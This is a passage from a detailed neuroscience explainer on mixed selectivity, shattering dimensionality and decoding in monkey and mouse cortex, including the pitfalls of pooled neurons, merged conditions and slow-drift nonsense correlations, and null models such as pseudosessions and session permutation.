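A population of "grandmother cells", each responding to just one of the 24 conditions, would also make every labelling readable. The team ruled this out by showing that responses were fairly dense, with each neuron responding to many conditions, and that the sparsest responses contributed little to the count.

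Rigotti, Barak and colleagues conclude that a linear readout of this activity could perform any two-choice task based on the 24 conditions. These tasks include telling recall trials from recognition trials, as the monkeys had to do, and millions of arbitrary groupings of the conditions. To illustrate this, they trained a simulated neuron to perform a new task using the recorded activity as its input. They also argue that the result counts against the idea that all the important nonlinear processing happens in the dendrites of individual neurons. If it did, the firing rates that one neuron passes to another could remain low-dimensional.

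### What the logarithm of the count measures

The team converted the count into a dimensionality, d, with the formula

d = log₂(N_c)

Rigotti et al. state that the formula holds when the number of inputs is sufficiently large. With N_c = 2²⁴, it gives d = 24, the maximum for 24 conditions.

This formula does not follow from Cover's count. For 24 points in general position and a decoder with eight weights, Cover's formula gives 781,312 labellings, whose base-2 logarithm is about 19.6, not 8. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that Cover's formula gives an upper bound on the number of labellings for points in any arrangement.

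The logarithm equals the dimensionality d, counting the offset from zero activity, under either of two assumptions. The first is that all c conditions evoke linearly independent patterns. A decoder can then label each condition freely, which gives 2^c labellings, and d = c. The second is that the conditions fall into d sets, where conditions in the same set evoke the same pattern and the patterns of different sets are linearly independent. A decoder can then label each set freely but must give every condition in a set the same label, which gives 2^d labellings. Purely selective neurons satisfy neither assumption, because they can give every condition its own pattern while keeping all the patterns in a small number of dimensions.

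In the first delay, the responses of purely selective neurons can span five dimensions, with three for the object, one for the task and one for the offset. A linear decoder's output is then the sum of a contribution from the object and another from the task. Changing the task shifts the output by the same amount for all four objects, so the objects labelled "yes" in one task must include all those labelled "yes" in the other. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to choose one set of objects inside another. Either task can have the larger set, but this counts the 16 cases with equal sets twice, so the total is 81 + 81 − 16 = 146 labellings. The base-2 logarithm of 146 is about 7.2, well above the true dimensionality of five.

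A similar argument applies to the second delay. If there is no noise and the purely selective neurons cover every value of each variable, a decoder can produce 146 labellings based on the task and the first object, and another 146 based on the task and the second object. Four labellings appear in both lists, so there are at least 288 in total. That is more than 2⁸ = 256, but the team reports fewer than eight dimensions for its simulated neurons. Noise, the accuracy required of the classifier or the method of estimating the count must have excluded some labellings that are separable in principle. The reported figure is close to the true maximum of eight dimensions for purely selective neurons, but the formula does not guarantee this agreement.

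It is safer to read d as the logarithm of the number of labellings the decoder can produce. The difference between the real and simulated neurons does not depend on converting that number to d, because the team counted labellings the same way for both. The recorded responses supported more than 65,000 times as many labellings as the simulated ones.

Measuring dimensionality more directly is difficult because noise gives the data extra dimensions. Even if the true averages for four conditions lie in a plane, estimates from a limited number of trials will almost never lie exactly in one. One remedy is to count only the independent directions along which the variance exceeds a threshold set by the noise. Fusi and colleagues write that this usually gives a lower bound, because the threshold depends on the largest noise component even if that component does not interfere with decoding. Counting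 the groupings that a decoder can separate on held-out trials avoids this problem because it accounts for the direction of the noise.

Rigotti and Fusi (2016), in *Estimating the dimensionality of neural responses with fMRI Repetition Suppression*, simulated a circuit that receives input from two areas with ten possible states each, and estimated its dimensionality using a noise threshold. The estimate was 19 when each neuron received input from only one area, and rose to about 99 as the neurons came to mix the two inputs equally. A brain area can therefore lie anywhere between the two extremes that the 2013 study compared.

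Other researchers average the decoder's accuracy instead of counting successes. Tang, Mattar and colleagues (2017), in *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations*, did this with fMRI recordings of people looking at twelve shapes. Testing all the labellings of twelve shapes required a lot of computation, so for their main analysis they chose 20 sets of four shapes and averaged accuracy over the 14 labellings of each set that used both labels. They argue that the average is robust to noise even when the result for a single labelling is not. But an average does not show whether every grouping is readable, which was the main finding of the 2013 study.

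*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) states that no existing estimator is robust to both noise and limited samples, and aims to provide a better one. In *Dimensionality*, Perich (2026) warns that relying too heavily on one interpretation of dimensionality may hold back progress in understanding the brain.

### Pooled and relabelled neurons

Warden and Miller did not record all 237 neurons at the same time, so the team built the population vector for each condition by combining responses that different neurons had given on separate trials of that condition. This common technique discards fluctuations that neurons share within a trial. The team reports that ignoring these correlations did not appreciably affect decoding accuracy.

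The correlations could matter more in larger populations, where shared noise can limit accuracy because it does not average out. A pooled population has no such limit, so some groupings may look easier to decode than they would be from neurons recorded together.

The team also needed populations larger than the 237 recorded neurons, so they created artificial neurons by relabelling the objects. For example, they took a recorded neuron's responses to objects A, B, C and D and assigned them to trials with objects B, D, A and C. The artificial neuron has the same kind of selectivity but different preferences. Four objects can be relabelled in 24 ways, including the original, so 237 recorded neurons can provide at most 5,688 distinct response profiles.

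This relabelling procedure assumes that no object is special, so that if one neuron prefers object C in a certain way, others prefer A, B and D in the same way. The assumption is plausible for arbitrary objects, but the procedure can add dimensions that the recorded neurons lack. For example, if every recorded neuron responded only to object C, the recordings would not distinguish A from B, but the relabelled population would. The team checked for this problem and reports that relabelling did not add artificial dimensions.

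Relabelling the objects cannot turn a purely selective neuron into a nonlinear mixed one, because a response that is a sum of separate contributions from the two objects and the task is still such a sum after the objects change names. The nonlinear mixing in the enlarged population therefore comes from the recordings, although some of the population's diversity comes from the relabelling procedure. Beyond 237 neurons, the curves estimate what a larger sample of area 46 would show if its neurons resembled the recorded ones.

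Alternating the tasks in blocks is another weakness of the design. A slow drift in a neuron's firing rate could make recall trials differ from recognition trials for reasons unrelated to the task, although switching repeatedly between the tasks reduces this risk. Kaufman, Benna, Rigotti, Fusi and colleagues acknowledge in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that it is still unclear how best to design experiments and analyse data to test for mixed selectivity.

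### Trials on which the monkeys made mistakes

In the third analysis, the team compared correct trials with error trials. The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task, so the comparison covers only the recall task, which has twelve conditions and 2¹² = 4,096 binary labellings. It uses the 121 neurons with enough error trials. During the delay after the second object, dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

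The numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4 percent, so the drop was not due to decoders being less accurate with fewer trials. The team also ruled out changes in the neurons' average firing rates, in the variability of individual neurons and in how sparse the activity was.

A monkey might make a mistake because it did not see an object properly or forgot it. To test this, the team trained decoders on correct trials to identify the first and second objects, then tested them on error trials and on correct trials left out of the training. The decoders performed equally well on both, and the team checked that this was not because they had reached the highest possible score. Area 46 therefore still carried information about which objects the monkey had seen, and in what order, when the monkey was about to respond incorrectly.

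The team split each neuron's response into a linear and a nonlinear part. Dimensionality was still significantly lower on error trials than on correct trials after they removed the linear part, but the difference was no longer significant when they removed the nonlinear part instead. The drop therefore came from the nonlinear part. This also explains how the identities could remain decodable, since a linear decoder can read a single variable from purely selective or linear mixed responses.

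Rigotti, Barak and colleagues suggest that the monkeys erred because downstream neurons could no longer obtain the combinations they needed. They speculate that influences outside the experimenter's control had mixed with the task variables in the neurons' responses, and argue on theoretical grounds that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such influences than purely selective ones. If they are right, the neurons may still have combined the variables on every error trial, but differently from one trial to the next. This would also lower the count, because a decoder needs patterns that recur.

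The evidence for this explanation is correlational. A lapse of attention, for example, could disturb the nonlinear responses in area 46 and separately cause the mistake by affecting another part of the brain. Fusi and colleagues note a similar collapse in dimensionality on error trials in rodent frontal cortex. However, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* that nonlinear mixing changed little with correct performance, so the relationship may depend on the task.

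Experimenters can change dimensionality with drugs. According to Fusi and colleagues, a moderate dose of amphetamine strengthened the separation of high-dimensional components of prefrontal activity, while higher doses weakened it. But amphetamine acts on much of the brain, so a change in behaviour under the drug would not show that those components caused the change. A more specific test would disrupt the nonlinear part of the responses in area 46 while leaving the linear part intact.

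Even if the nonlinear responses guide behaviour, the result does not show which labellings matter. On the logarithmic scale, a fall from 12 to 11 means that half of the 4,096 labellings are no longer readable. The monkey's response may depend on only a few of these. The rest would become unreadable at the same time because they rely on the same nonlinear responses, even if no downstream neuron has ever used them.

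Comparing correct trials with errors can also miss information that an animal needs. A monkey cannot perform the recall task without knowing which two objects it saw, yet the objects' identities were just as decodable from area 46 when it failed as when it succeeded. In the fMRI experiment on shapes described earlier, a similar lack of difference in early visual cortex suggested that the signal there did not guide the response. The same reasoning would wrongly suggest that the monkeys did not use the identities. They may have used the identities in area 46 but failed at a later step, such as combining them with the task, or they may have relied on the same information elsewhere in the brain.

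## Recordings from other brain areas, and variables that could not be decoded

The 2013 result came from 237 neurons in one part of monkey prefrontal cortex, a region known for its flexibility. If a linear decoder can separate conditions in as many ways using neurons from visual or motor cortex, the result reflects a general property of cortex and is weak evidence about what prefrontal cortex does in particular.

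The widest test so far covers 43 areas of mouse cortex. In a November 2024 preprint, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed 13,733 neurons from the public recordings of the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on a shared task. The final version, with more than 14,000 neurons, appeared in *Nature* on 15 July 2026, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*. In the task, a mouse turns a wheel to move a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen and earns water for turning it the correct way. Within each block of trials, the stimulus appears on one side 80 percent of the time, and the favoured side switches between blocks.

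### Do neurons fall into types?

Posani and colleagues first asked whether the neurons within an area form distinct groups whose members respond similarly. This matters for decoding because if an area had five groups, and all the neurons within each group responded identically, the area's activity could have at most five dimensions.

The team used regression to estimate how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables: block, stimulus side, contrast, choice, outcome, wheel speed, whisking and licking. Each neuron then became a point in a space with one axis per variable. An algorithm sorted the points into clusters, and the team calculated a silhouette score, which compares a neuron's average distance a to the others in its own cluster with its average distance b to those in the nearest other cluster:

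silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Tight, well-separated clusters score near 1, but a long, thin cloud of points with no gaps can also score well when cut into pieces. The team therefore generated artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, ran the same algorithm on them, and repeated this 100 times. They called an area clustered only if its real neurons scored significantly higher than the artificial ones.

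Twenty areas had enough suitable neurons for this clustering test, and three passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex. Small samples can hide clusters, but the primary motor area failed even though its sample had more than 500 neurons. Clustering weakened from the sensory end to the cognitive end of the cortical hierarchy, an ordering of areas based on their anatomical connections (correlation of −0.63). When the team pooled neurons from the whole cortex, clusters reappeared because areas differ from one another.

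The variables that mattered most for the clusters in the primary visual area were block, whisking, contrast and choice. Only contrast is visual, so these clusters were less specialized than SciTechDaily's description suggests. It calls the clustered neurons specialists, such as visual neurons that respond to particular sensory features. Other studies have found distinct groups in rodent orbitofrontal cortex, and The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a 2023 conference session at which researchers argued over whether such groups are typical.

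### Dimensionality along the mouse hierarchy

Posani and colleagues measured dimensionality over a fixed set of 16 conditions. These combined four variables, each reduced to two values: stimulus left or right, contrast low or high, block left or right, and whisking weak or strong. They left out the animal's choice because well-trained mice rarely turn the wheel the wrong way when the stimulus appears on the favoured side.

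Their first measure was the participation ratio, which describes how evenly the condition averages spread over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes of the cloud of averages, then

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio is 2 when two directions have equal variance, but about 1.2 when their variances are 9 and 1, because the second direction contributes little. The ratio rose along the hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.75.

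Posani and colleagues connect this rise to the decline in clustering with a formula for the highest participation ratio to expect from randomly placed clusters. For M conditions, k clusters and a spread of σ within each cluster, it is

PR_max = M k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

With 16 conditions and five perfectly tight clusters, the formula gives 3.6. If the neurons within each cluster vary as much as the clusters themselves (σ = 1), it gives 8.6. The formula predicted the measured values fairly well across areas, with a correlation of 0.72.

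However, the participation ratio does not show whether neurons mix variables nonlinearly. A population of purely selective neurons that represents four binary variables equally strongly places the 16 conditions at the corners of a four-dimensional cube, which has a participation ratio of 4. The mouse areas had values of roughly 2 to 6.

### How the mouse study defined shattering dimensionality

The second measure was shattering dimensionality, which the preprint defines as the fraction of random balanced dichotomies that a linear decoder can read from held-out trials with at least two-thirds accuracy. (The main text gives the threshold as 65 percent.) The team tested 200 random dichotomies per area, using populations resampled to 640 neurons so that areas with more recorded cells had no advantage. In nearly all of the 16 areas plotted, the fraction was about 0.9 or higher, with no difference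 between sensory and cognitive areas.

Before measuring shattering dimensionality, the team merged conditions that a decoder could not tell apart, so the dichotomies could divide fewer than the original 16 conditions. They trained a decoder on every pair of conditions, merged any group that could not be told apart with two-thirds accuracy, and repeated this until every remaining pair was distinguishable. The number of conditions left ranged from five, in a part of somatosensory cortex, to all 16, in the secondary motor area. It rose along the hierarchy with a correlation of 0.74.

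In the dorsal retrosplenial area, on the inner surface of the hemisphere, this procedure merged the 16 conditions into eight. Only 256 of the 65,536 ways to label the original 16 conditions keep each merged group together. One of the eight contained every combination of stimulus side and contrast that occurred during strong whisking in one of the two blocks. Since that merged condition includes both left and right stimuli, no dichotomy of the eight conditions corresponds to stimulus side. The area therefore scored close to the maximum on a test that did not measure whether a decoder could read stimulus side, one of the task's main variables.

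The merging step is reasonable because an area that receives no information about contrast can't make contrast decodable. Counting this against the area's dimensionality would confuse which variables it encodes with how it arranges them. In an April talk abstract, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, Posani (2026) explicitly describes separability as maximal "when accounting for information that is actually encoded in each area". But merging means that "near maximal" is relative to a different set of conditions in each area.

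The two-thirds threshold is also lenient. In the earlier example of three binary variables, purely selective neurons made only seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies perfectly separable. But with hardly any noise, some flat boundary puts at least six of the eight conditions on the correct side for each of the other 28, which is 75 percent accuracy, so in principle all 35 pass. The team's linear decoder, a support vector machine, would do slightly worse because it finds no useful boundary for the three XORs of two variables or the XOR of all three. The remaining 31 dichotomies would pass, which gives a shattering dimensionality of 0.89 without any nonlinear mixing.

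Noise in real neurons would push many of those 75 percent scores below the threshold, so this doesn't show that the mouse neurons are purely selective. But it means a score of about 0.9 is weak evidence of nonlinear mixing unless we know how purely selective neurons with the same noise would have scored. The 2013 study simulated such neurons for comparison.

These results may explain why the paper's title changed between preprint and publication. The preprint's "always high-dimensional" was true of shattering dimensionality but not of the participation ratio, which was low in primary sensory areas. The published title's "highly separable" describes only shattering dimensionality, which was high everywhere. This explanation is a guess, because neither Posani's abstract nor Columbia University's announcement, the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons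 are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, gives a reason for the change.

### Monkey recordings in which dimensionality fell

An earlier study by von Nicolai, Brincat and colleagues (2018) found the opposite trend across six areas of monkey cortex while the animals categorised stimuli by shape, direction of motion or colour. Dimensionality fell steadily from the visual areas, through areas in temporal and parietal cortex and the frontal eye fields, to lateral prefrontal cortex. Activity in the visual areas MT and V4 followed the physical stimulus closely. Prefrontal activity mostly reflected what the stimulus meant for the task, such as its category or the current rule.

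Categorisation alone could produce this fall in dimensionality. Suppose a monkey sorts eight colours into two categories. If an area responds differently to each colour, its responses can span seven dimensions, but if it responds only to the category, they span just one. The task in the 2013 prefrontal recordings could not be simplified in this way, because the monkey had to remember exactly which two objects it had seen and in what order. Prefrontal dimensionality may therefore have been high in one experiment and low in the other because the animals had to do different things. Von Nicolai and colleagues also suggest that dimensionality in higher areas may be specific to the current task.

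The choice of conditions probably explains part of the disagreement with the mouse data. The monkey experiment varied the stimuli along several visual features, which gave visual areas many differences to detect. The mouse experiment varied only two visual variables, each with two values, and its other two variables were the block and the animal's whisking. An area that responded only to the visual stimulus could distinguish at most four of the 16 conditions. The design therefore favoured areas that also received information about movement and context, because they could distinguish more.

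Shattering dimensionality after merging is consistent with the monkey result. If a prefrontal population reduced eight colours to two categories, merging would leave two conditions, and the single dichotomy between them would be decodable, so the area would get a perfect score. The participation ratio and the number of distinguishable conditions do conflict with the monkey result, because both rose along the mouse hierarchy.

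Training may matter too. The mice had practised one fairly simple task extensively, which Posani and colleagues name as the major limitation of their study, since several complex tasks might reveal more clustering. The monkeys, by contrast, had to switch between rules. Neither study varied training and task separately, so we can't tell how much of the difference each explains.

Two brain imaging studies also measured dimensionality. In humans, *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* reports that it was low in early visual areas and much higher in frontoparietal regions. The study counted the dimensions needed to reproduce the differences between responses to 33 images with r² above 0.9. Noise can raise this count, so noisier responses in some regions could explain part of the difference. *Predictions enable top-down pattern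 separation in the macaque face-processing hierarchy* used the participation ratio and found that it was higher in the most advanced of three face areas when faces appeared without context. When the monkeys could predict which face was coming, the ratio rose in the two lower areas. An area's dimensionality for similar stimuli can therefore depend on what the animal expects, which makes a fixed ranking of areas by dimensionality doubtful.

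### What a successful decoder says about one area

If separability is close to its maximum throughout the cortex, then decoding a variable from an area is poor evidence that the area specialises in it. Suppose a variable can always be decoded from an area that specialises in it, and 90 percent of arbitrary groupings can be decoded from an area with no special role. Decoding the variable then multiplies the odds that the area specialises in it by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, while failing to decode it rules specialisation out.

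These odds apply to groupings of conditions that the area already distinguishes. Mouse areas differed in which conditions they distinguished, with the number ranging from five to 16, so measuring this is more informative than testing whether a chosen grouping of those conditions can be decoded.

Posani and colleagues note that random connections can produce high separability without any learning, so it may not need a functional explanation. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped to collect the recordings, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to build because its axons don't have to reach precise targets.

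### What mouse frontal cortex did not reveal

Wool, Lak and colleagues studied the mouse secondary motor area, a frontal region involved in decisions, in *Mouse frontal cortex nonlinearly encodes sensory, choice and outcome signals*, a 2023 preprint. They imaged 89,092 cells over 36 sessions with a fluorescent indicator of neural activity. Six mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. The mice had to keep still for about a second after the pattern appeared, until a sound cued them to respond.

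A correct response earned 2.4 microlitres of sugar water on one side and 1.2 on the other. The larger reward switched sides without warning after 125 to 225 trials. The mice learned this, and when the pattern was faint they tended to choose the side with the larger reward.

After the mouse had responded and learned the outcome, the population encoded choice and outcome jointly as an XOR, which corresponds to the correct side. If the mouse chose left correctly or right incorrectly, the correct side was left, and otherwise it was right. A linear decoder could therefore read the correct side from the activity, which it couldn't do if choice and outcome were encoded only as separate signals. On most trials the visible pattern also indicated the correct side, but the decoder could read it even on trials with no visible pattern, where the mouse could have known it only by combining its choice with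 the outcome.

This XOR has an obvious meaning, unlike most of the groupings in the 2013 study, but that doesn't show that the mouse used it. The pattern was equally likely to appear on either side on every trial, so knowing the last correct side did not help predict the next one.

Wool and colleagues could not significantly decode the reward block, meaning which side currently gave the larger reward, at any point in the trial, although it influenced the animals' choices. They also tested whether each variable improved predictions of an individual cell's activity by more than 1 percent of its variance. Outcome did so in 24.2 percent of cells, stimulus in 7.5 percent, choice in 4.9 percent and the reward block in 0.002 percent.

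Decoding the upcoming choice also partly failed. Activity during the delay predicted which way the mouse would turn, but the stimulus influenced both the activity and the choice, which was enough to explain the correlation. In other tasks, where rodents had to remember a stimulus or choose between two arms of a maze, researchers have found signals in this area for the upcoming choice or for which option would give more reward. The variables that can be decoded from this area therefore evidently depend on the task.

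### When a failure to decode is informative

A failure to decode a variable is more convincing if the same method can decode other variables from the same recordings. Wool and colleagues could decode the stimulus and the outcome, so poor recordings do not explain why they could not decode the reward block. The mice acted on the block, so their brains must have stored it somewhere, and the failure suggests that it was not stored in the recorded cells. The recordings came from the upper layers of the cortex, in one hemisphere at a time, so the result doesn't cover the deeper layers.

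The main reservation is limited statistical power. Mice completed an average of 578 trials per session in the 80 behavioural sessions that Wool and colleagues report, and blocks lasted about 175 trials, so a session typically had three or four blocks. The stimulus side was drawn afresh on every trial, so one session gives hundreds of independent samples for relating stimulus side to neural activity, but only a few for relating the block to it.

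To judge significance, the team compared how well their decoder predicted the real sequence of blocks and sequences generated at random by the same rules. After the response cue, the decoder appeared to predict the real blocks, but it predicted the random ones about as well. Because each session had so few switches between blocks, this comparison could easily miss a weak block signal. Combining 36 sessions makes that less likely, and the single-cell results also suggest that there is no block signal, but neither rules out a weak one spread over many cells.

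A linear decoder can also miss information that is present. The size of the available reward depended on the stimulus side and the block together:

| Stimulus | Block in which left pays more | Block in which right pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Large reward | Small reward |
| Right | Small reward | Large reward |

Available reward is thus the XOR of stimulus side and block, so the block is also the XOR of stimulus side and available reward. Wool and colleagues could decode available reward after the mouse had responded, and on a correct trial the side and the reward together determine the block. In principle, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear decoder could recover the block from those two signals even where a linear decoder fails.

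These four conditions allow three balanced dichotomies, and only two were significantly decodable. If the failure to decode the third is real, the same population combined choice with outcome nonlinearly but did not combine side with reward this way, at least not strongly. The evidence is limited because the available-reward signal was itself weak (it mattered for only 0.16 percent of cells) and the test had much less power for the block than for variables that changed on every trial.

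In the International Brain Laboratory data, by contrast, activity in the same area, the secondary motor area, distinguished all 16 conditions, including the two blocks. Those blocks changed where the stimulus was likely to appear rather than the size of the reward for a correct response, so the area may represent expectations about stimulus location but not about reward size. But the left and right blocks also occurred at different times in each session, so slow drift in the recordings could have helped the decoder separate them. To judge how informative a failure to decode is, researchers could add artificial block signals of known strength to recordings like those of Wool and colleagues and find the weakest one the test detects.

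## Decoding irrelevant variables: real information and statistical artefacts

A decoder can often read out a variable that has no bearing on the correct response or the reward. Some of these variables are irrelevant only on the current trial. An animal told to judge motion can ignore colour, but it will need colour when the instruction changes. Others never matter in the task but still reach the animal's senses, such as stimulus width in a learning experiment covered in the next section. Others have no connection with the experiment, like the coin toss in another building, and if a decoder seems to read out one of these, something is wrong with the analysis.

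### A feature the monkeys had to ignore

In an experiment published in 2013, Valerio Mante and colleagues recorded neural activity in two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. A cue indicated which feature to judge. Red and green dots appeared 650 milliseconds later and stayed for 750 milliseconds, with some of them moving together to the left or right. After a further delay, the monkey looked at one of two targets, one red and one green, which swapped places at random between trials. On motion trials the correct target was the one in the direction of motion, and on colour trials it was the one that matched the more common colour. Six strengths of motion, six of colour, two cues and two choices gave 144 possible combinations.

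The recordings, made in and around the frontal eye fields, included 762 units in one monkey and 640 in the other. A unit is a single neuron or a few whose signals the electrode could not separate. The original analysis gave each stimulus feature one fixed direction in population space, and the signal along that direction faded soon after the dots appeared.

Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalysed the data with a model that allows several directions per variable:

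Y = x₁W₁S₁ + x₂W₂S₂ + … + noise

Y holds the firing rate of every neuron at every moment of a trial, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the values of the task variables on that trial. The columns of each W are patterns of activity across the neurons, and the matching S gives each pattern's strength over time. The model had terms for colour, motion, context and choice, and for the strength of the colour and motion signals regardless of direction.

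Every variable required at least two patterns, and at least three in one monkey. Information about the dots moved from one pattern to another rather than fading, so an analysis that followed only the early pattern missed it.

The ignored feature could also be decoded. In the monkey with the clearer results, Aoi and colleagues could decode motion about 150 milliseconds after the dots appeared and colour after about 200, whichever feature the monkey had to judge. The decoded values were slightly closer to zero for the ignored feature, which suggests that the brain filtered it only a little. The monkey's choice probably does not explain this result, because colour did not determine the correct choice on motion trials.

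The analysis coded colour by the target it favoured, not as red or green. Because the targets swapped places, the coded variable is an XOR of the dominant colour and the arrangement of the targets. The activity recorded on motion trials therefore reflected the response that the ignored colour would have indicated, and working out that response takes more processing than registering the colour itself.

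This information is real, but the monkeys needed colour on the other trials, so it is not evidence that prefrontal cortex carries features an animal has no use for. The result also leaves open how the brain selects the right feature. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found that two kinds of model fitted prefrontal responses in context-dependent decisions equally well. Interactions within prefrontal cortex change with the context in one model, while inputs from sensory areas change slightly in the other.

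### How slow drift produces false decoding

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, used public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice that were watching visual stimuli, and compared each neuron's minute-by-minute firing rate with the price of Bitcoin during the recording. The correlation was significant at the 5 percent level for 70.5 percent of the neurons. When random numbers replaced the price, the figure was 4.9 percent, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the correlation with Bitcoin was still significant for 34.7 percent of the neurons.

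The mice had no access to the market. But firing rates and prices both change slowly, and the standard test treats every measurement as independent evidence. Suppose two unrelated series each have T measurements, with correlations of ρ₁ and ρ₂ between neighbouring values that die away geometrically over longer gaps. The correlation between the two series then varies by chance about as much as it would with only

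T_eff = T(1 − ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

independent measurements. For 200 trials and neighbouring correlations of 0.95 in both series, T_eff is about 10. A test that assumes 200 independent trials will report a significant correlation in roughly two-thirds of such cases instead of 5 percent. As this reasoning predicts, the number of significant neurons dropped sharply when Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the price.

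Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, showed that decoders have the same problem and that cross-validation does not solve it. He simulated ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials and tried to predict two variables unrelated to their activity. One was a block variable that switched every 50 to 70 trials, and the other was a continuous variable that drifted like the neurons, as running speed might. The table shows how often the neurons appeared to improve predictions on held-out trials.

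| How the held-out trials were chosen | Block variable | Continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| In runs of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Always later than the training trials | 1% | 61% |

Cross-validation fails here for much the same reason that testing on new trials of the same conditions does not rule out arbitrary groupings. Drift gives each part of the session its own pattern of activity, so a held-out trial resembles the training trials recorded around the same time. A decoder with ten neurons and a threshold has eleven adjustable weights, usually enough to label the session's three or four blocks in any way. In effect, the decoder detects when a trial was recorded, which determines its block.

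### Null models that keep the drift

To check whether a decoder has picked up more than the time, a researcher needs a null model. It should generate data in which the variable is unrelated to the neurons but both still change as slowly as they did in the experiment. Shuffling individual measurements is not enough, because it destroys the slow changes. When Meijer tested the neurons against shuffled prices, 41.5 percent were still significant.

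If the experimenter generated the variable at random, Harris recommends the pseudosession method. The researcher draws new sequences of blocks by the rule that produced the real one, retrains the decoder on each with the same neural data, and counts how often it does at least as well as it did on the real sequence. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a neuron that drifts out of the electrode's range after the first 100 trials, which happened to be a block in which stimuli were more likely on the left. The neuron seems to signal the block, but its activity will predict many of the random sequences just as well, so the apparent effect is no longer significant. Wool and colleagues made this comparison when they failed to find a signal of the reward block in mouse frontal cortex.

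Experimenters do not control an animal's choices or running speed, so they cannot redraw them. For these variables Harris suggests session permutation, which pairs the neural activity from each session with the behaviour from another. The method needs at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. It can still mislead if recording quality and the animal's performance both decline across sessions, because the true pairs will then match better than the false ones for that reason alone.

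With a single session, a researcher can use the linear shift method, which compares a stretch of behaviour with the neural activity recorded at the same time and with activity from slightly earlier and later. The method requires that one of the two series has no trend that recurs from session to session, such as a steady slowing of responses.

These methods worked on the cryptocurrency data. Session permutation, which substituted prices from other dates, reduced the share of significant neurons from 70.5 percent to 5.6 percent, and the linear shift method reduced it to 4.2 percent. After correction for multiple tests, almost no neurons remained significant.

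### The dispute over action values

Slow drift has also cast doubt on the widely accepted finding, reported in many studies, that neurons in the striatum represent action values. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn from reward. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, and it changes slowly as the animal learns.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and compared those rates with action values from unrelated simulated learning sessions. A standard analysis classified 42 percent of the neurons as action-value neurons, although a little under 10 percent would be expected by chance at its significance threshold. The same analysis detected 42 percent of simulated neurons that did follow an action value. Finding many such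 neurons in a recording is therefore little evidence that the area represents action values, at least if its neurons drift as much as the simulated ones.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied session permutation to recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. Earlier researchers had identified action-value neurons in these recordings, but under this test the number fell to chance level. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that the claim of action values in the striatum still needs a sound test, not that it is false.

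Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own recordings from rats choosing between two sides of a maze. They used four tests designed to account for drift. Three detected action-value signals in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth, session permutation, detected fewer action-value neurons, but still more than chance in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and parts of the striatum.

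The session permutation result is the strongest part of the reply because it avoids two weaknesses that affect other tests. First, two of the tests scramble the neural activity by phase randomization, which produced many false positives in Harris's simulations. Shin and colleagues found no such excess, but they simulated neurons with weaker drift, chosen to match their recordings. Second, their pseudosessions depend on a model of how the rats learn, because action values depend on the rat's own choices and the experimenter cannot simply redraw them.

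Session permutation may even be too strict for this experiment. The better side of the maze switched with every block of about 40 trials, so the action values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition, depending on which side was better first. If a neuron's activity tracks action value in one session, it will also correlate with the values from another, so the null model contains some of the signal it should exclude. Pseudosessions with the same block structure have the same problem. The problem probably also weakened Wool and colleagues' test for the reward block, since their blocks alternated too, although the lengths varied more. Harris advises experimenters to randomize the timing of blocks between sessions, which makes the substitute sequences less like the real one.

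### Mixed selectivity that comes from related variables

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raise a second objection, which doesn't depend on drift. A neuron's activity might track the animal's probability of choosing an action rather than the action's value. The activity would then correlate with the values of both actions, but a noisy test may detect only one of these correlations and classify the neuron as an action-value neuron. The researcher would then be attributing real information to the wrong variable.

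The same kind of error can make a purely selective neuron look mixed. Suppose a neuron fires at 25 pulses per second when a mouse moves its whiskers and at 5 when it does not, and responds to nothing else. If the mouse whisks only when picture B appears in context 2, the neuron's average rates in the four conditions are 5, 5, 5 and 25, the same as those of the nonlinear mixed neuron in the first table. An experimenter who did not measure whisking would conclude that the neuron combines picture and context.

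Pseudosessions would not reveal this mistake, because picture and context do affect the neuron, through whisking. Harris notes that testing whether they affect it beyond what whisking explains is much harder than testing whether two series are related at all, and that neither pseudosessions nor session permutation can do it. A researcher who has measured whisking can compare trials with the same amount of it, but that would fail in this example because whisking and the condition coincide completely.

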